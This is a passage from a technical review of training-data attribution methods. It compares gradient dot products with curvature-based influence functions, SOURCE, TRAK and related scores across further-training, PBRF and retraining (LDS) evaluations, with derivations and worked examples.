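The procedure makes two copies of the model. One trains further on the full data, and the other on the same data without the photograph. The difference between their losses on the query is the photograph's effect. The full-data copy is necessary because further training would change an unconverged model's loss on the query even if no data were removed. The order of the examples also affects the outcome, so Wei and colleagues repeat each run with 100 random seeds, which fix that order, and average the results.

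In practice, they leave an example out by subtracting 1/N of its loss from the loss of every batch, a method from Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. For their main results, they use the average over all the leave-one-out runs as the baseline, because subtracting the full-data run left an error on two datasets. This error shifted every score up or down by an amount that varied between epochs (passes through the training data). The new baseline measures each example against the other examples they removed.

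### How the target leads to both scores

Let θ₀ be the finished model's parameters, r the gradient of the average training loss at θ₀, and d the change in the parameters during further training. If the model has converged, r is zero. A first-order approximation replaces the training loss with a straight slope and adds a penalty that keeps d small. Further training on the full data then minimises

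r · d + (λ/2)‖d‖²

The solution is d = −r/λ. Removing example z changes the slope to r − g/N, so the solution becomes −(r − g/N)/λ. Subtracting the first solution from the second cancels r and leaves g/(Nλ), and the chain rule gives

change in query loss ≈ (q · g)/(Nλ)

This is the gradient dot product times a constant. The argument does not justify dividing by the gradients' lengths, so it does not yield gradient cosine similarity.

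A second-order approximation includes the curvature as well:

r · d + ½dᵀHd + (λ/2)‖d‖²

It has a minimum only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue of H. Removing z now changes both the slope and the curvature, and the difference between the two solutions is approximately

(1/N)(H + λI)⁻¹(g + H_z d)

where H_z is the Hessian of the loss on z alone and d is the parameter change in the full-data run. For a converged model d is zero, and multiplying by q gives the damped influence function. This derivation requires neither a convex loss nor a converged model, but for an unconverged model it produces the extra term H_z d, which existing methods leave out. Wei and colleagues also leave it out of their experiments. They point out that g + H_z d is roughly the gradient of z after the full-data run, so a future method could include the term without computing H_z.

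### Data, methods and metric

The experiments cover six datasets.

| Data | Task | Model | Examples left out, one at a time | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Predict a number | Small network | 100 | 500 epochs |
| Energy | Predict a number | Small network | 100 | 500 epochs |
| FICO | Classify credit risk | Small network | 100 | 200 epochs |
| Folktables | Classify income as above or below $50,000 | Small network | 100 | 25 epochs |
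| CIFAR-10 | Classify images | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 epochs |
| SST-2 | Classify the sentiment of short texts | BERT | 50 | 1 epoch |

The small network has two hidden layers of 128 units. ResNet-9 is a convolutional image classifier, and BERT is a pretrained language model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. Further training used a tenth of the original learning rate. Computation limited the number of examples because the SST-2 runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

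The comparison included eight methods. Two of them, the gradient dot product and gradient cosine similarity, use only gradients. The other six are conjugate gradients, LiSSA with the GGN, LiSSA with the exact Hessian, EK-FAC, TRAK with a single model, and DataInf, a fast approximation to the influence function.

For each query, every method produces a list of scores, one for each left-out example, and further training produces a matching list of measured effects. The metric is the cosine similarity between these two lists, not between two gradients. It equals 1 when the scores are proportional to the effects. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it, but wrong signs or relative sizes lower it. It is stricter than Pearson correlation, which also stays the same when a constant is added to every score.

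### First-order scores start high and fade

On the tabular data, the dot product started with one of the highest similarities of any method and generally did better than gradient cosine similarity. Both declined with further training, at a rate that depended on the dataset. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA with the GGN did not decline and sometimes improved, but neither reached the first-order scores' initial peak within the training Wei and colleagues ran. On Folktables, conjugate gradients overtook the first-order scores late in the run, after those scores had fallen.

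The remaining methods did less well or less consistently. LiSSA with the exact Hessian was always worse than LiSSA with the GGN. EK-FAC fell below LiSSA on Concrete, Energy and FICO, but matched or beat it on the other three datasets. Single-model TRAK approximated further training poorly, though TRAK is designed to average over many models.

The results were similar when measured by rank correlation instead of cosine similarity. They were also similar when the further training used the Adam optimiser, except that the first-order scores on Folktables peaked after a few epochs instead of at the start, and the scores for conjugate gradients and LiSSA on Concrete and Energy rose and then fell. Averaging over more seeds brought the measured effects closer to the predictions in every case, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 seeds. An experiment with only one seed would therefore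 have underrated the methods, especially the first-order ones, which gained most from averaging.

Every method did much worse on images and text. On SST-2, nearly all the left-out examples had effects close to zero, and one or two had large effects. The same two training texts, the negative "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and the positive "a fresh infusion", were the most influential for almost every query. On CIFAR-10, the effects had a long positive tail and almost no negative one. None of the gradient-based scores reproduced these patterns well, and LiSSA seemed to get worse as the models grew. The dot product's advantage is therefore firmly established only for small networks on tabular data. Wei and colleagues say that the scores on the two larger models may not resemble further training at all.

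### Why the ranking depends on the amount of training

A simple case explains the decline. Suppose the loss is a bowl with constant curvature H, and let δ be the gap between the parameters of the run without z and those of the run with it. Ignoring the tiny change in curvature from removing one example, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η updates the gap by

δ ← δ − η(Hδ − g/N)

This is LiSSA's update with g/N in place of the query gradient, so after T steps the component of g/N along a direction with eigenvalue σ is multiplied by the same factor as in the previous section:

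[1 − (1 − ησ)^T] / σ

Further training therefore starts at the dot product and moves towards the influence function, just as the solver does.

The two-parameter example from the previous section shows the size of the change. There, the exact influences of a and b are 0.1 and 2, and their dot products are 10 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.009, further training gives these effects, multiplied by N:

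| Steps | Effect of a | Effect of b | Cosine with dot products | Cosine with exact influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.331 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.19 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The dot product's falling curve resembles what Wei and colleagues found, but the influence function's rise to a perfect score differs from their results. There are at least two likely reasons for this difference.

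The choice of damping, λ, may explain some of the gap between influence functions and the first-order peak. Stopping further training after T steps at learning rate η has roughly the same effect as damping of 1/(ηT), just as stopping LiSSA early does. Wei and colleagues used damping of 0.01 for conjugate gradients and LiSSA. For FICO and Folktables, where the learning rate was 0.0001, it would take a million steps of further training to match that value, and their runs were far shorter. The two solvers were therefore predicting large movements along flat directions in which the model had barely started to move. Wei and colleagues also noticed that the similarities rose as they increased the damping, and they say that further tuning might help. They suggest that damping could interpolate between first- and second-order methods, since a very large value gives the same ranking as the dot product.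 A natural way to do this would be to match the damping to the amount of further training, but they did not test it.

The other reason is that a neural network's loss is nonconvex, so σ can be negative. Where it is, 1 − ησ is greater than 1 and the gap grows exponentially. In their ResNet experiments, Schioppa and colleagues estimated the most negative eigenvalue at about −5. They then measured the growth by continuing to train BERT and a ResNet with extra weight on 16 training examples. The parameters diverged from those of an unmodified run exponentially in the sum of the learning rates, even though both runs used the same batches in the same order. Any score that relies on a linear approximation around the starting point must eventually fail under such growth, whether or not it includes curvature.

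Schioppa and colleagues tested this prediction with 32 training examples, 16 test examples and nine repetitions. They reduced the weight of one training example at a time, continued training, and correlated the resulting changes in test loss with influence scores from the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and stayed around zero. The correlation for the ResNet was never as high and also declined. They conclude that influence methods can predict the effects of only a limited amount of fine-tuning.

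They also prove a general version of the update above for stochastic gradient descent. A change at one step alters the gradients at later steps through the Hessian, and TracIn's sum of dot products leaves this out. Using many checkpoints doesn't fix this, because the sum still treats each step's effect as independent of earlier steps.

### Why DataInf behaves like a dot product

DataInf is meant to approximate an influence function, but in Wei and colleagues' comparison it behaved surprisingly like the dot product. Its scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the dot product's and faded in the same way, though they generally matched further training slightly better.

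Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, designed the method for large models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They start from a curvature estimate that needs only first derivatives. Let g₁, …, g_N be the loss gradients of the N training examples. For a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy, the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ can stand in for the Hessian. The matrix to invert is then

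(1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI

which is the same as the average of the N matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI. DataInf inverts each of these and averages the inverses, instead of averaging first and inverting once. The two operations generally give different answers, as they do with ordinary numbers: the average of 1/1 and 1/9 is 0.56, while 1 divided by the average of 1 and 9 is 0.2.

The swap makes the calculation easy because gᵢgᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning that it acts along a single direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives its damped inverse directly:

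(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

Averaging over the training set and multiplying by q and g gives the score

(1/λ) [q · g − (1/N) Σᵢ (q · gᵢ)(gᵢ · g) / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

The first term is the dot product, and the sum is a correction. DataInf calculates both separately for each layer, using that layer's own λ, and adds up the values. Wei and colleagues infer from their results that the correction is small.

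The formula shows why the correction tends to be small. Each matrix in the correction acts along one direction and shrinks it by the fraction ‖gᵢ‖²/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²), which is always less than 1. The eigenvalues of the average of N such matrices add up to less than 1, so the total shrinkage across the whole layer is less than it would take to remove one direction completely. Without this limit, the correct inverse shrinks each direction by σ/(σ + λ) relative to the dot product, so hundreds of steep directions can each lose almost their entire contribution. DataInf can differ greatly from the dot product only if a few directions account for most of the dot product.

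Suppose the training set contains only the two examples with gradients a = (10, 0) and b = (0, 2), the query gradient is (1, 1), and λ = 1.

| Score | Example a | Example b | a divided by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| DataInf | 5.05 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Average first, then invert | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The correct order of operations reverses the ranking, while DataInf stays close to the dot product.

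Kwon and colleagues report a clearer advantage for DataInf over the dot product. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with LoRA on text-classification data in which they had flipped 20 per cent of the labels, and computed the damped influence function exactly. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, with the smallest LoRA matrices, the correlation with exact influence was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA, which ran for only 10 iterations and had not converged. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the LoRA matrices grew, as their theory predicts, because their bound on the error from swapping the two operations grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer.

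These results are compatible with Wei and colleagues'. If the correlations are treated as cosines of angles, a score with a similarity of 0.95 to the dot product could have a correlation of up to about 0.75 with exact influence when the dot product's own correlation is 0.50. A small correction to the dot product can therefore help noticeably, but a benchmark that uses DataInf to represent influence functions mostly compares the dot product with a slightly adjusted version of it.

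### The proximal Bregman response function

Further training mixes the effect of removing an example with drift, noise and the choice of stopping point. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, who produced the five-part breakdown of errors described earlier, removed these complications by changing the training objective. Their target is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters that minimises

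(1/N) Σᵢ D(yᵢ, yᵢ⁰) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where yᵢ is the network's output on training example i with parameters θ, and yᵢ⁰ is the finished model's output on it.

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at yᵢ lies above its tangent at yᵢ⁰:

D(y, y⁰) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y⁰) − ∇ℓ(y⁰) · (y − y⁰)

For squared error, ½(y − t)² with target t, this simplifies to ½(y − y⁰)², so the model trains on its own earlier predictions instead of the labels. The second term raises the loss on z to undo that example's effect, and the third keeps the parameters near θ₀.

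Without the second term, θ₀ is already the best solution, even if the original training was unfinished. Any movement is therefore a response to removing z. Now treat the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and the loss as quadratic in the outputs. With d = θ − θ₀, the objective becomes

½dᵀGd − (1/N) g · d + (λ/2)‖d‖²

where G is the GGN. Its minimum is at d = (1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹g, and multiplying by q gives exactly the damped influence function. An influence estimate can differ from the PBRF only because of the linear approximation and errors in computing the inverse.

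Bae and colleagues found the linearisation and solver errors to be small. They removed 20 training examples, one at a time, and trained from θ₀ under each objective for half the original number of epochs. On MNIST handwritten digits, influence estimates from LiSSA had Pearson correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF across five architectures. Their correlations with the results of ordinary continued training without the example ranged from −0.28 to 0.51. Linearisation and solver errors were larger for a small Transformer language model than for the other networks, but still far smaller than the gaps caused by changing the objective.

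They also tried a target very close to the one Wei and colleagues used. They did two further training runs, one with the example and one without, and subtracted the first from the second. The following correlations are for small networks and influence functions that use the exact Hessian.

| Data | Continued training, no subtraction | Continued training, full-data run subtracted | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
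| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the full-data run removes much of the mismatch, which supports Wei and colleagues' decision to adjust for further training. The PBRF reduces it further on every dataset. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what people usually use them to estimate. Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF's unusual objective was chosen to be close to influence functions. The derivation supports this objection, since the target includes the GGN and the damping. A high correlation shows that the approximations work, but it gives no reason to prefer this target over another.

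### Grosse and colleagues' comparison with dot products

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to check EK-FAC before applying it to large language models, and included LiSSA and the gradient dot product for comparison. Their smaller tests used small fully connected networks on tabular regression data, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They computed scores for 500 random training examples, optimised the PBRF objective to convergence, and averaged the Pearson correlations between the scores and the PBRF results over ten seeds with different test examples.

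EK-FAC and LiSSA had higher correlations than the dot product on every task. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and took far less time when there were several queries.

The same ranking held for a language model with 810 million parameters, which Grosse and colleagues tested on five queries, including one about inflation and one about shutting down an AI system. They could only approximate the PBRF, by taking many Adam steps, because they could not be sure of solving the objective accurately at this scale. The training passages that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, whereas the dot product's top passages had no noticeable connection to it. This comparison is useful supporting evidence because it doesn't depend on the PBRF, though shared words don't prove that a passage affected the model's answer.

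Grosse and colleagues take the results to mean that accurate influence estimates need the GGN. For the PBRF, this is nearly true by construction, since the linearised solution contains the inverse of the damped GGN. The more informative result is that EK-FAC's simplifications lose little accuracy compared with LiSSA.

### Why the two targets favour different scores

The targets differ mainly in how far the model has moved when it is measured. After only a few gradient steps of further training, the other data have done little to counteract the removal of z, so the model's movement is still close to a multiple of g, which is the assumption behind using the dot product. The PBRF describes the model at the end of an optimisation, when the penalty for changing the other predictions balances the effect of removing z. By then the model has stopped moving in steep directions but has moved a long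 way in flat ones, and the inverse GGN accounts for this difference.

Damping also works differently in the two tests. In the PBRF, λ is part of the target, so an influence function with the same λ automatically has the right damping. With further training, the learning rate and number of steps set the effective damping, and a method's λ can easily be wrong. Raising λ in the PBRF would also bring its results closer to the dot product, so even in that test, curvature helps only at the damping the experimenters chose.

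The PBRF is a suitable target for someone who wants to know how the trained model would change if one example no longer counted towards the training loss and the model's other predictions stayed roughly fixed. Short further training suits someone who plans to fine-tune. Schioppa and colleagues tested short further training on misclassified test examples. For each one, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, relabelled them with the test example's correct class, and trained for at most 50 more steps. On SST-2, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random training examples from the same class. On CIFAR-10, where the influence scores had also predicted changes in loss less well, it raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average.

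## Predicting the result of retraining on part of the data

Further training and the PBRF both start from a finished model, but people who ask where a model learned something usually want to know how it would have turned out if its developers had trained it from scratch without some of the data. The best curvature-based methods predict this better than first-order scores do, with an LDS from about 1.5 to more than 5 times as high. In the earliest comparisons, influence functions did nearly as badly as dot products.

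### The fragility debate

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi argued that influence functions are fragile in deep learning, and their paper shaped how the field saw the method. Park and colleagues cite it when they call influence estimates unreliable for non-convex models, and Deng and colleagues say that influence functions are commonly understood to be brittle.

Part of the problem was the test. Like Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues measured an example's true effect by continuing to train the already trained network without that example. Bae, Ng and colleagues replied in 2022 that if the network had not converged, this may mostly measure the effect of training for longer.

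Retraining from scratch avoids this problem but introduces randomness. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites three papers that found leave-one-out effects unreliable because the initial weights and the order of the data change from run to run. One of them is Epifano and colleagues' 2023 re-examination of the fragility result. These replies show that a method could fail the old tests for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, but they don't show that influence functions predict retraining well.

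### Noise from random seeds

The leave-one-out tests described earlier showed that variation between training runs with different random seeds can hide the effect of a single example. A simple calculation shows how much this limits each kind of test.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 photographs, and their true effects on a query's loss have a standard deviation of 0.001. Changing the seed varies the loss with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table gives the highest correlation a perfect attribution method could reach in each of three tests.

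| Test | Variation due to the data | Variation due to the seed | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one photograph, train once | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Keep a random half, train once | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Keep a random half, average five runs | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.98 |

LDS uses large subsets because, when half the photographs change at once, their effects add up to a variation of 0.001 × √50,000 / 2 = 0.11, which is larger than the noise.

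Real networks behave similarly. Bae and colleagues computed LDS for subsets of several sizes, and every method's score dropped sharply when the subsets left out only one example. They also tested influence functions on linear and logistic regression, solving for the exact optimum so that the seed made no difference. The correlations there were close to 1, and removing a single example was the easiest case to predict. The contrast fits the seed-noise explanation, although linear models also satisfy the influence function's other assumptions.

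Leave-one-out tests can still work with a small training set and many runs. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 small on 1,024 examples and removed 50 of them one at a time, repeating each removal with 50 paired seeds. Two curvature-based methods described below, LoGRA and LoRIF, had average rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues defined distributional attribution in 2025 to account for randomness in training. As *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* describes it, training produces a distribution of possible models, and the task is to predict how that distribution changes when data are removed. The change could be a shift in the average output or a difference between the whole distributions. On this view, a single retrained model is one random draw, and no method should be expected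 to predict it. Averaging several runs for each subset, as good LDS evaluations do, estimates the shift in average output.

The number of runs also affects comparisons between methods. Noise lowers every method's correlation by roughly the same factor, so it also shrinks the gaps between methods. Bae and colleagues found that more runs per subset raised LDS, especially for TRAK, influence functions and their own method.

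### TRAK against TracIn and older influence functions

Park and colleagues published the first large comparison by LDS in 2023. CIFAR-2 contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and QNLI is the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. The number of trained models used for each score is in brackets.

| Data and model | TracIn | Influence function with LiSSA | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
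| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 0.056 (100) | not reported | 0.203 (5) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.271 (20) |
| QNLI, BERT-base | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.416 (10) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.188 (100) |

TracIn and the LiSSA-based influence function both predicted the results of retraining very poorly. On QNLI, their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. TracIn scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, where it used 20 models and the influence function used one. The influence function scored higher on ImageNet, where it used 20 models. Influence functions based on Arnoldi iteration were not very predictive either. A version of TracIn that uses cosine similarity performed about as well as TracIn, so gradient length doesn't explain the low scores.

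TRAK did much better than TracIn on CIFAR-10, where its LDS was 4.8 times as high when both methods used 20 models. Removing the examples it scored highest also had a larger effect. Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, then removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores for a given image and caption and retrained. The normalised similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 when the scores came from TRAK and by 0.04 when they came from TracIn. Removing the nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation lowered it by 0.11.

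These results count against the particular influence functions in the comparison, not against curvature, since TRAK also inverts a curvature matrix. LiSSA was seriously handicapped because Park and colleagues used only the gradients of the last layer; with more layers, the solver diverged or ran out of memory. Even with this restriction, LiSSA took about 20,000 minutes of computing on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 for TRAK.

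TracIn was also at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues, to make it practical to run, used random projection to compress its gradients to between 500 and 1,000 numbers, while TRAK kept 4,000 to 20,000. Projecting to k numbers adds an error to the cosine between two gradients. The standard deviation of this error is about 1/√k, which is 0.045 for k = 500 and 0.007 for k = 20,000. If most training examples have gradients nearly perpendicular to the query's, an error of 0.045 can change much of their ranking, though averaging over models may reduce the error.

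Two steps in TRAK's procedure also gave it an advantage on this test. Its ensemble was trained on random halves of the data, as were the models in the test, and on CIFAR-10 Park and colleagues chose how many scores to leave nonzero by cross-validating on LDS.

A difference that matters less than it seems is the choice of output. TRAK predicts the log-odds of the correct class, f = log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the loss. The loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so

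gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of f

For one query and one model, switching from f to the loss multiplies all the dot products by the same negative number, which reverses their order. It also reverses the order of the retrained outputs, because the loss falls whenever f rises. The two reversals cancel, so the LDS of a dot product from a single model stays the same as long as each subset has one retrained model. The choice between f and the loss matters only when scores or outputs are averaged over several models or checkpoints, or when the method builds its curvature matrix from the gradients of f, as TRAK does.

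### SOURCE: following the effect of an example through training

Influence functions are computed only at the end of training, while TracIn adds up effects throughout training without accounting for how later steps change them. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced, estimates how much of each effect remains at the end of training.

Suppose training uses example z at step k. Removing z shifts the parameters slightly at that step. Each later step of gradient descent multiplies this shift by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. Multiplying the initial shift by all these factors gives the effect on the final parameters. This calculation, called unrolling, works without a unique minimum or a converged model. But it requires storing every step of training, and Bae and colleagues know of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

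SOURCE makes the calculation affordable by dividing training into a few segments, usually three. Within each segment it treats the average gradient g, the average Hessian H and the learning rate as constant. For a segment of K steps, the two quantities it needs are

shift created in the segment: r = (1/N) [I − exp(−ηKH)] H⁻¹g

fraction of an earlier shift that survives the segment: S = exp(−ηKH)

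With three segments, the predicted change in the query's loss when z is removed is

q · (r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁)

In a direction with curvature σ, the formula for r multiplies the gradient by (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ. The same factor appeared earlier for a solver stopped before convergence, so with a single segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence function with damping 1/(ηK). The training run now determines the damping, which was previously a free choice. In directions of high curvature, S is close to zero, so later training on the other data erases the shift.

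The two-parameter example from earlier shows the difference. Its curvatures are 100 and 1, the query gradient is (1, 1), and the training gradients are (10, 0) for a and (0, 2) for b. We use two segments with ηK = 0.05 each and hold the gradients fixed. All values in the table are multiplied by N.

| Quantity | Example a | Example b |
|---|---|---|
| Effect created in each segment | 0.099 | 0.098 |
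| Part of the first segment's effect left at the end | 0.0007 | 0.093 |
| SOURCE score | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Sum of dot products over both segments | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Undamped influence function | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Adding up dot products ranks *a* first by a wide margin because it doesn't account for how quickly *a*'s effect levels off within a segment or how completely the next segment erases it. The influence function ranks *b* first but overstates its effect about tenfold, because it assumes training has converged along the flat direction.

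### SOURCE's results

Bae and colleagues trained a three-layer network for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and measured LDS on 100 random halves of the data.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA, fast version | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
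| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

This comparison is fairer to TracIn than the earlier one. Bae and colleagues gave TracIn six checkpoints and full gradients instead of projected ones, while the EK-FAC influence function used only the final model. The influence function still scored 1.5 times as high as TracIn with one model and 2.1 times as high with ten.

Averaging over ten models hardly helped TracIn, but it raised the influence function's score by half. Averaging removes errors that vary from model to model, so TracIn's main error seems to be one that all ten models share. Ignoring curvature would cause such an error. Because averaging helped the influence function more, a comparison with one model per method understates the gap that appears with ten.

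HYDRA's results support the same explanation. Its fast version follows every step of training but sets the Hessian to zero, so each parameter shift stays unchanged to the end of training. It stored far more checkpoints than SOURCE but reached only about a third of SOURCE's LDS.

Some of SOURCE's lead over the influence function probably comes from a difference in damping. Bae and colleagues set the influence function's damping to 0.00000001 to stay close to TRAK, which uses none. With the learning rate, momentum and batch size they report for this network, a single-segment SOURCE implies damping of about 0.002, more than 100,000 times as much. Better tuning of the influence function's damping might have narrowed the gap.

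SOURCE's lead was larger when training stopped early. In one set of tests, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the labels or target values and trained for only three epochs. In another, they trained in two stages, for example on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and asked how the first stage affected the final model. An influence function can't separate the stages, so they pooled the data from both when computing it. In these settings, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten models. Even for linear models, SOURCE predicted the outcome of a short training run better than the influence function did, though its advantage shrank as the run got longer.

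With ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9. However, it needs saved checkpoints and details of the training run, and its running time is about that of an EK-FAC influence function times the number of checkpoints.

### The same gradients with and without curvature

The methods compared so far differed in several ways. Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of curvature, because their gradient dot product and one of their influence functions use gradients taken from the same final model and compressed in the same way.

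They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 232,585 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103. For the LDS, they trained five models from scratch on each of 100 random halves of the passages. LoGRA compresses each layer's gradients by random projection and applies a damped GGN-style inverse to them. TrackStar is similar, with some additions for tracing facts.

| Method | Share of each gradient kept | LDS |
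|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 1/64 | 0.058 |
| TrackStar | 1/64 | 0.262 |
| LoGRA | 1/64 | 0.312 |
| LoGRA | 1/256 | 0.214 |
| LoGRA | 1/1,024 | 0.137 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | all | 0.394 |

Adding the inverse raised the LDS from 0.058 to 0.312, a factor of 5.4. Both methods took about 210 seconds to answer 487 queries. Compression clearly lowers the scores, so methods that compress by different amounts are hard to compare. But LoGRA scored more than twice as high as the dot product while storing only a sixteenth as many numbers.

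LoRIF, the method that Li and colleagues propose, shows where the improvement comes from. It estimates only the r steepest directions of the curvature. With σᵢ as the curvature in direction i, its score is

(1/λ) [q · g − Σᵢ σᵢ/(σᵢ + λ) × qᵢgᵢ]

where the sum covers only those r directions. This is the dot product with most of the contribution from the steepest directions taken out. When r is zero, nothing is taken out and the score is the plain dot product. With a sixteenth of each gradient kept, correcting 4,096 directions per layer gave an LDS of 0.353, and correcting 16,384 gave 0.388, almost as high as EK-FAC with full gradients. The largest layers have 147,456 directions at this level of compression.

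Much of the dot product's error on this model therefore comes from giving steep directions too much weight. This may also help explain why Arnoldi-based influence functions, which keep only the steep directions, do badly.

Li and colleagues could not retrain larger models hundreds of times, so for OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they used the tail-patch score, which needs less compute. This test takes the eight highest-ranked training examples for a query, trains the finished model on them for one step and measures how much more probable the query's text becomes. With the same compression, the dot product scored 0.41 per cent and LoGRA 0.55 per cent, only 1.3 times as high. The results on further training would lead us to expect a smaller gap, since curvature has little time to matter in one step. With a plain gradient step and uncompressed gradients, the dot product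 should score higher than LoGRA, so it may still trail here because of the compression or the optimiser.

### Curvature from sampling

The Bayesian influence function, introduced earlier, samples parameter settings near the trained parameters θ₀ instead of inverting a Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, the probability of drawing a setting θ is proportional to

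exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²)

Parameter settings with a low training loss are more likely to be sampled, and the constant γ keeps the samples close to θ₀. The score of a training example is the covariance between its loss and the query's loss across the samples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the example is helpful.

A short calculation shows how curvature enters. Near a minimum the training loss is approximately quadratic, so the samples form a bell-shaped cloud whose covariance matrix is (NH + γI)⁻¹. Each example's loss changes approximately in proportion to its gradient, so the covariance of the two losses is

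qᵀ(NH + γI)⁻¹g = (1/N) qᵀ(H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹g

This is the damped influence function. If the samples didn't depend on the training loss and spread equally in all directions, their covariance matrix would be I/γ and the score would be the dot product divided by γ.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, the Bayesian influence function had about the same LDS as EK-FAC over five repetitions of the experiment, slightly lower when the experiment covered more training examples and slightly higher when it covered fewer. Both beat TRAK and a gradient-similarity score. The Bayesian influence function's result is independent support for using curvature, because its errors come from imperfect sampling, while EK-FAC's come largely from simplifying the curvature matrix. But the sampling errors can be serious. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian influence function did worse than EK-FAC, which the paper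 attributes to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

### Where first-order scores keep up

Using a curvature matrix doesn't guarantee a better score. On FashionMNIST, TracIn scored 0.20 and TRAK scored 0.08 with one model. TRAK scored higher than TracIn only when it used ten models, so its advantage in its original comparison depended heavily on ensembling.

In the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and colleagues also found less difference between first- and second-order scores on neural networks than on linear models. They graded each method's LDS as similar to chance, better than chance or much better than chance. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, influence functions with exact inversion, conjugate gradients or LiSSA were much better than chance, while TracIn, the dot product and cosine similarity were only better than chance. For neural networks, conjugate gradients and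 LiSSA fell to the same grade as the three first-order scores, exact inversion and Arnoldi fell to chance level, and only TRAK kept the top grade.

These ties don't show that curvature is useless for neural networks. With only three grades, methods that tie can still differ greatly. The benchmark tested against 50 models, each trained on a different random half of the data, so seed noise lowered all the scores. Deng and colleagues also tuned the methods only enough to avoid numerical instability, and limited tuning matters more for an iterative solver than for a dot product. The benchmark doesn't include EK-FAC, the solver used for the stronger influence-function results on FashionMNIST and WikiText-103.

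The influence functions in *dattri* were too computationally demanding to run on its larger models: a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-2, a music generator with 13 million parameters and a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The first-order scores could be computed, but their LDS was negligible. Only TRAK with an ensemble predicted the retrained models' outputs to any useful degree.

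## What happens when only the curvature estimate changes

Most comparisons so far changed the gradients, the checkpoints or the damping along with the curvature estimate. Two experiments keep the trained model and its gradients fixed and change only that estimate. Hong and colleagues start with the exact Hessian and simplify it one step at a time. Wang and colleagues start with EK-FAC, one of those simplifications, and correct its errors. In both, a more accurate matrix generally gives a higher LDS. Only Wang and colleagues include the gradient dot product, and only as the starting point of a solver.

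### From the Hessian to K-FAC

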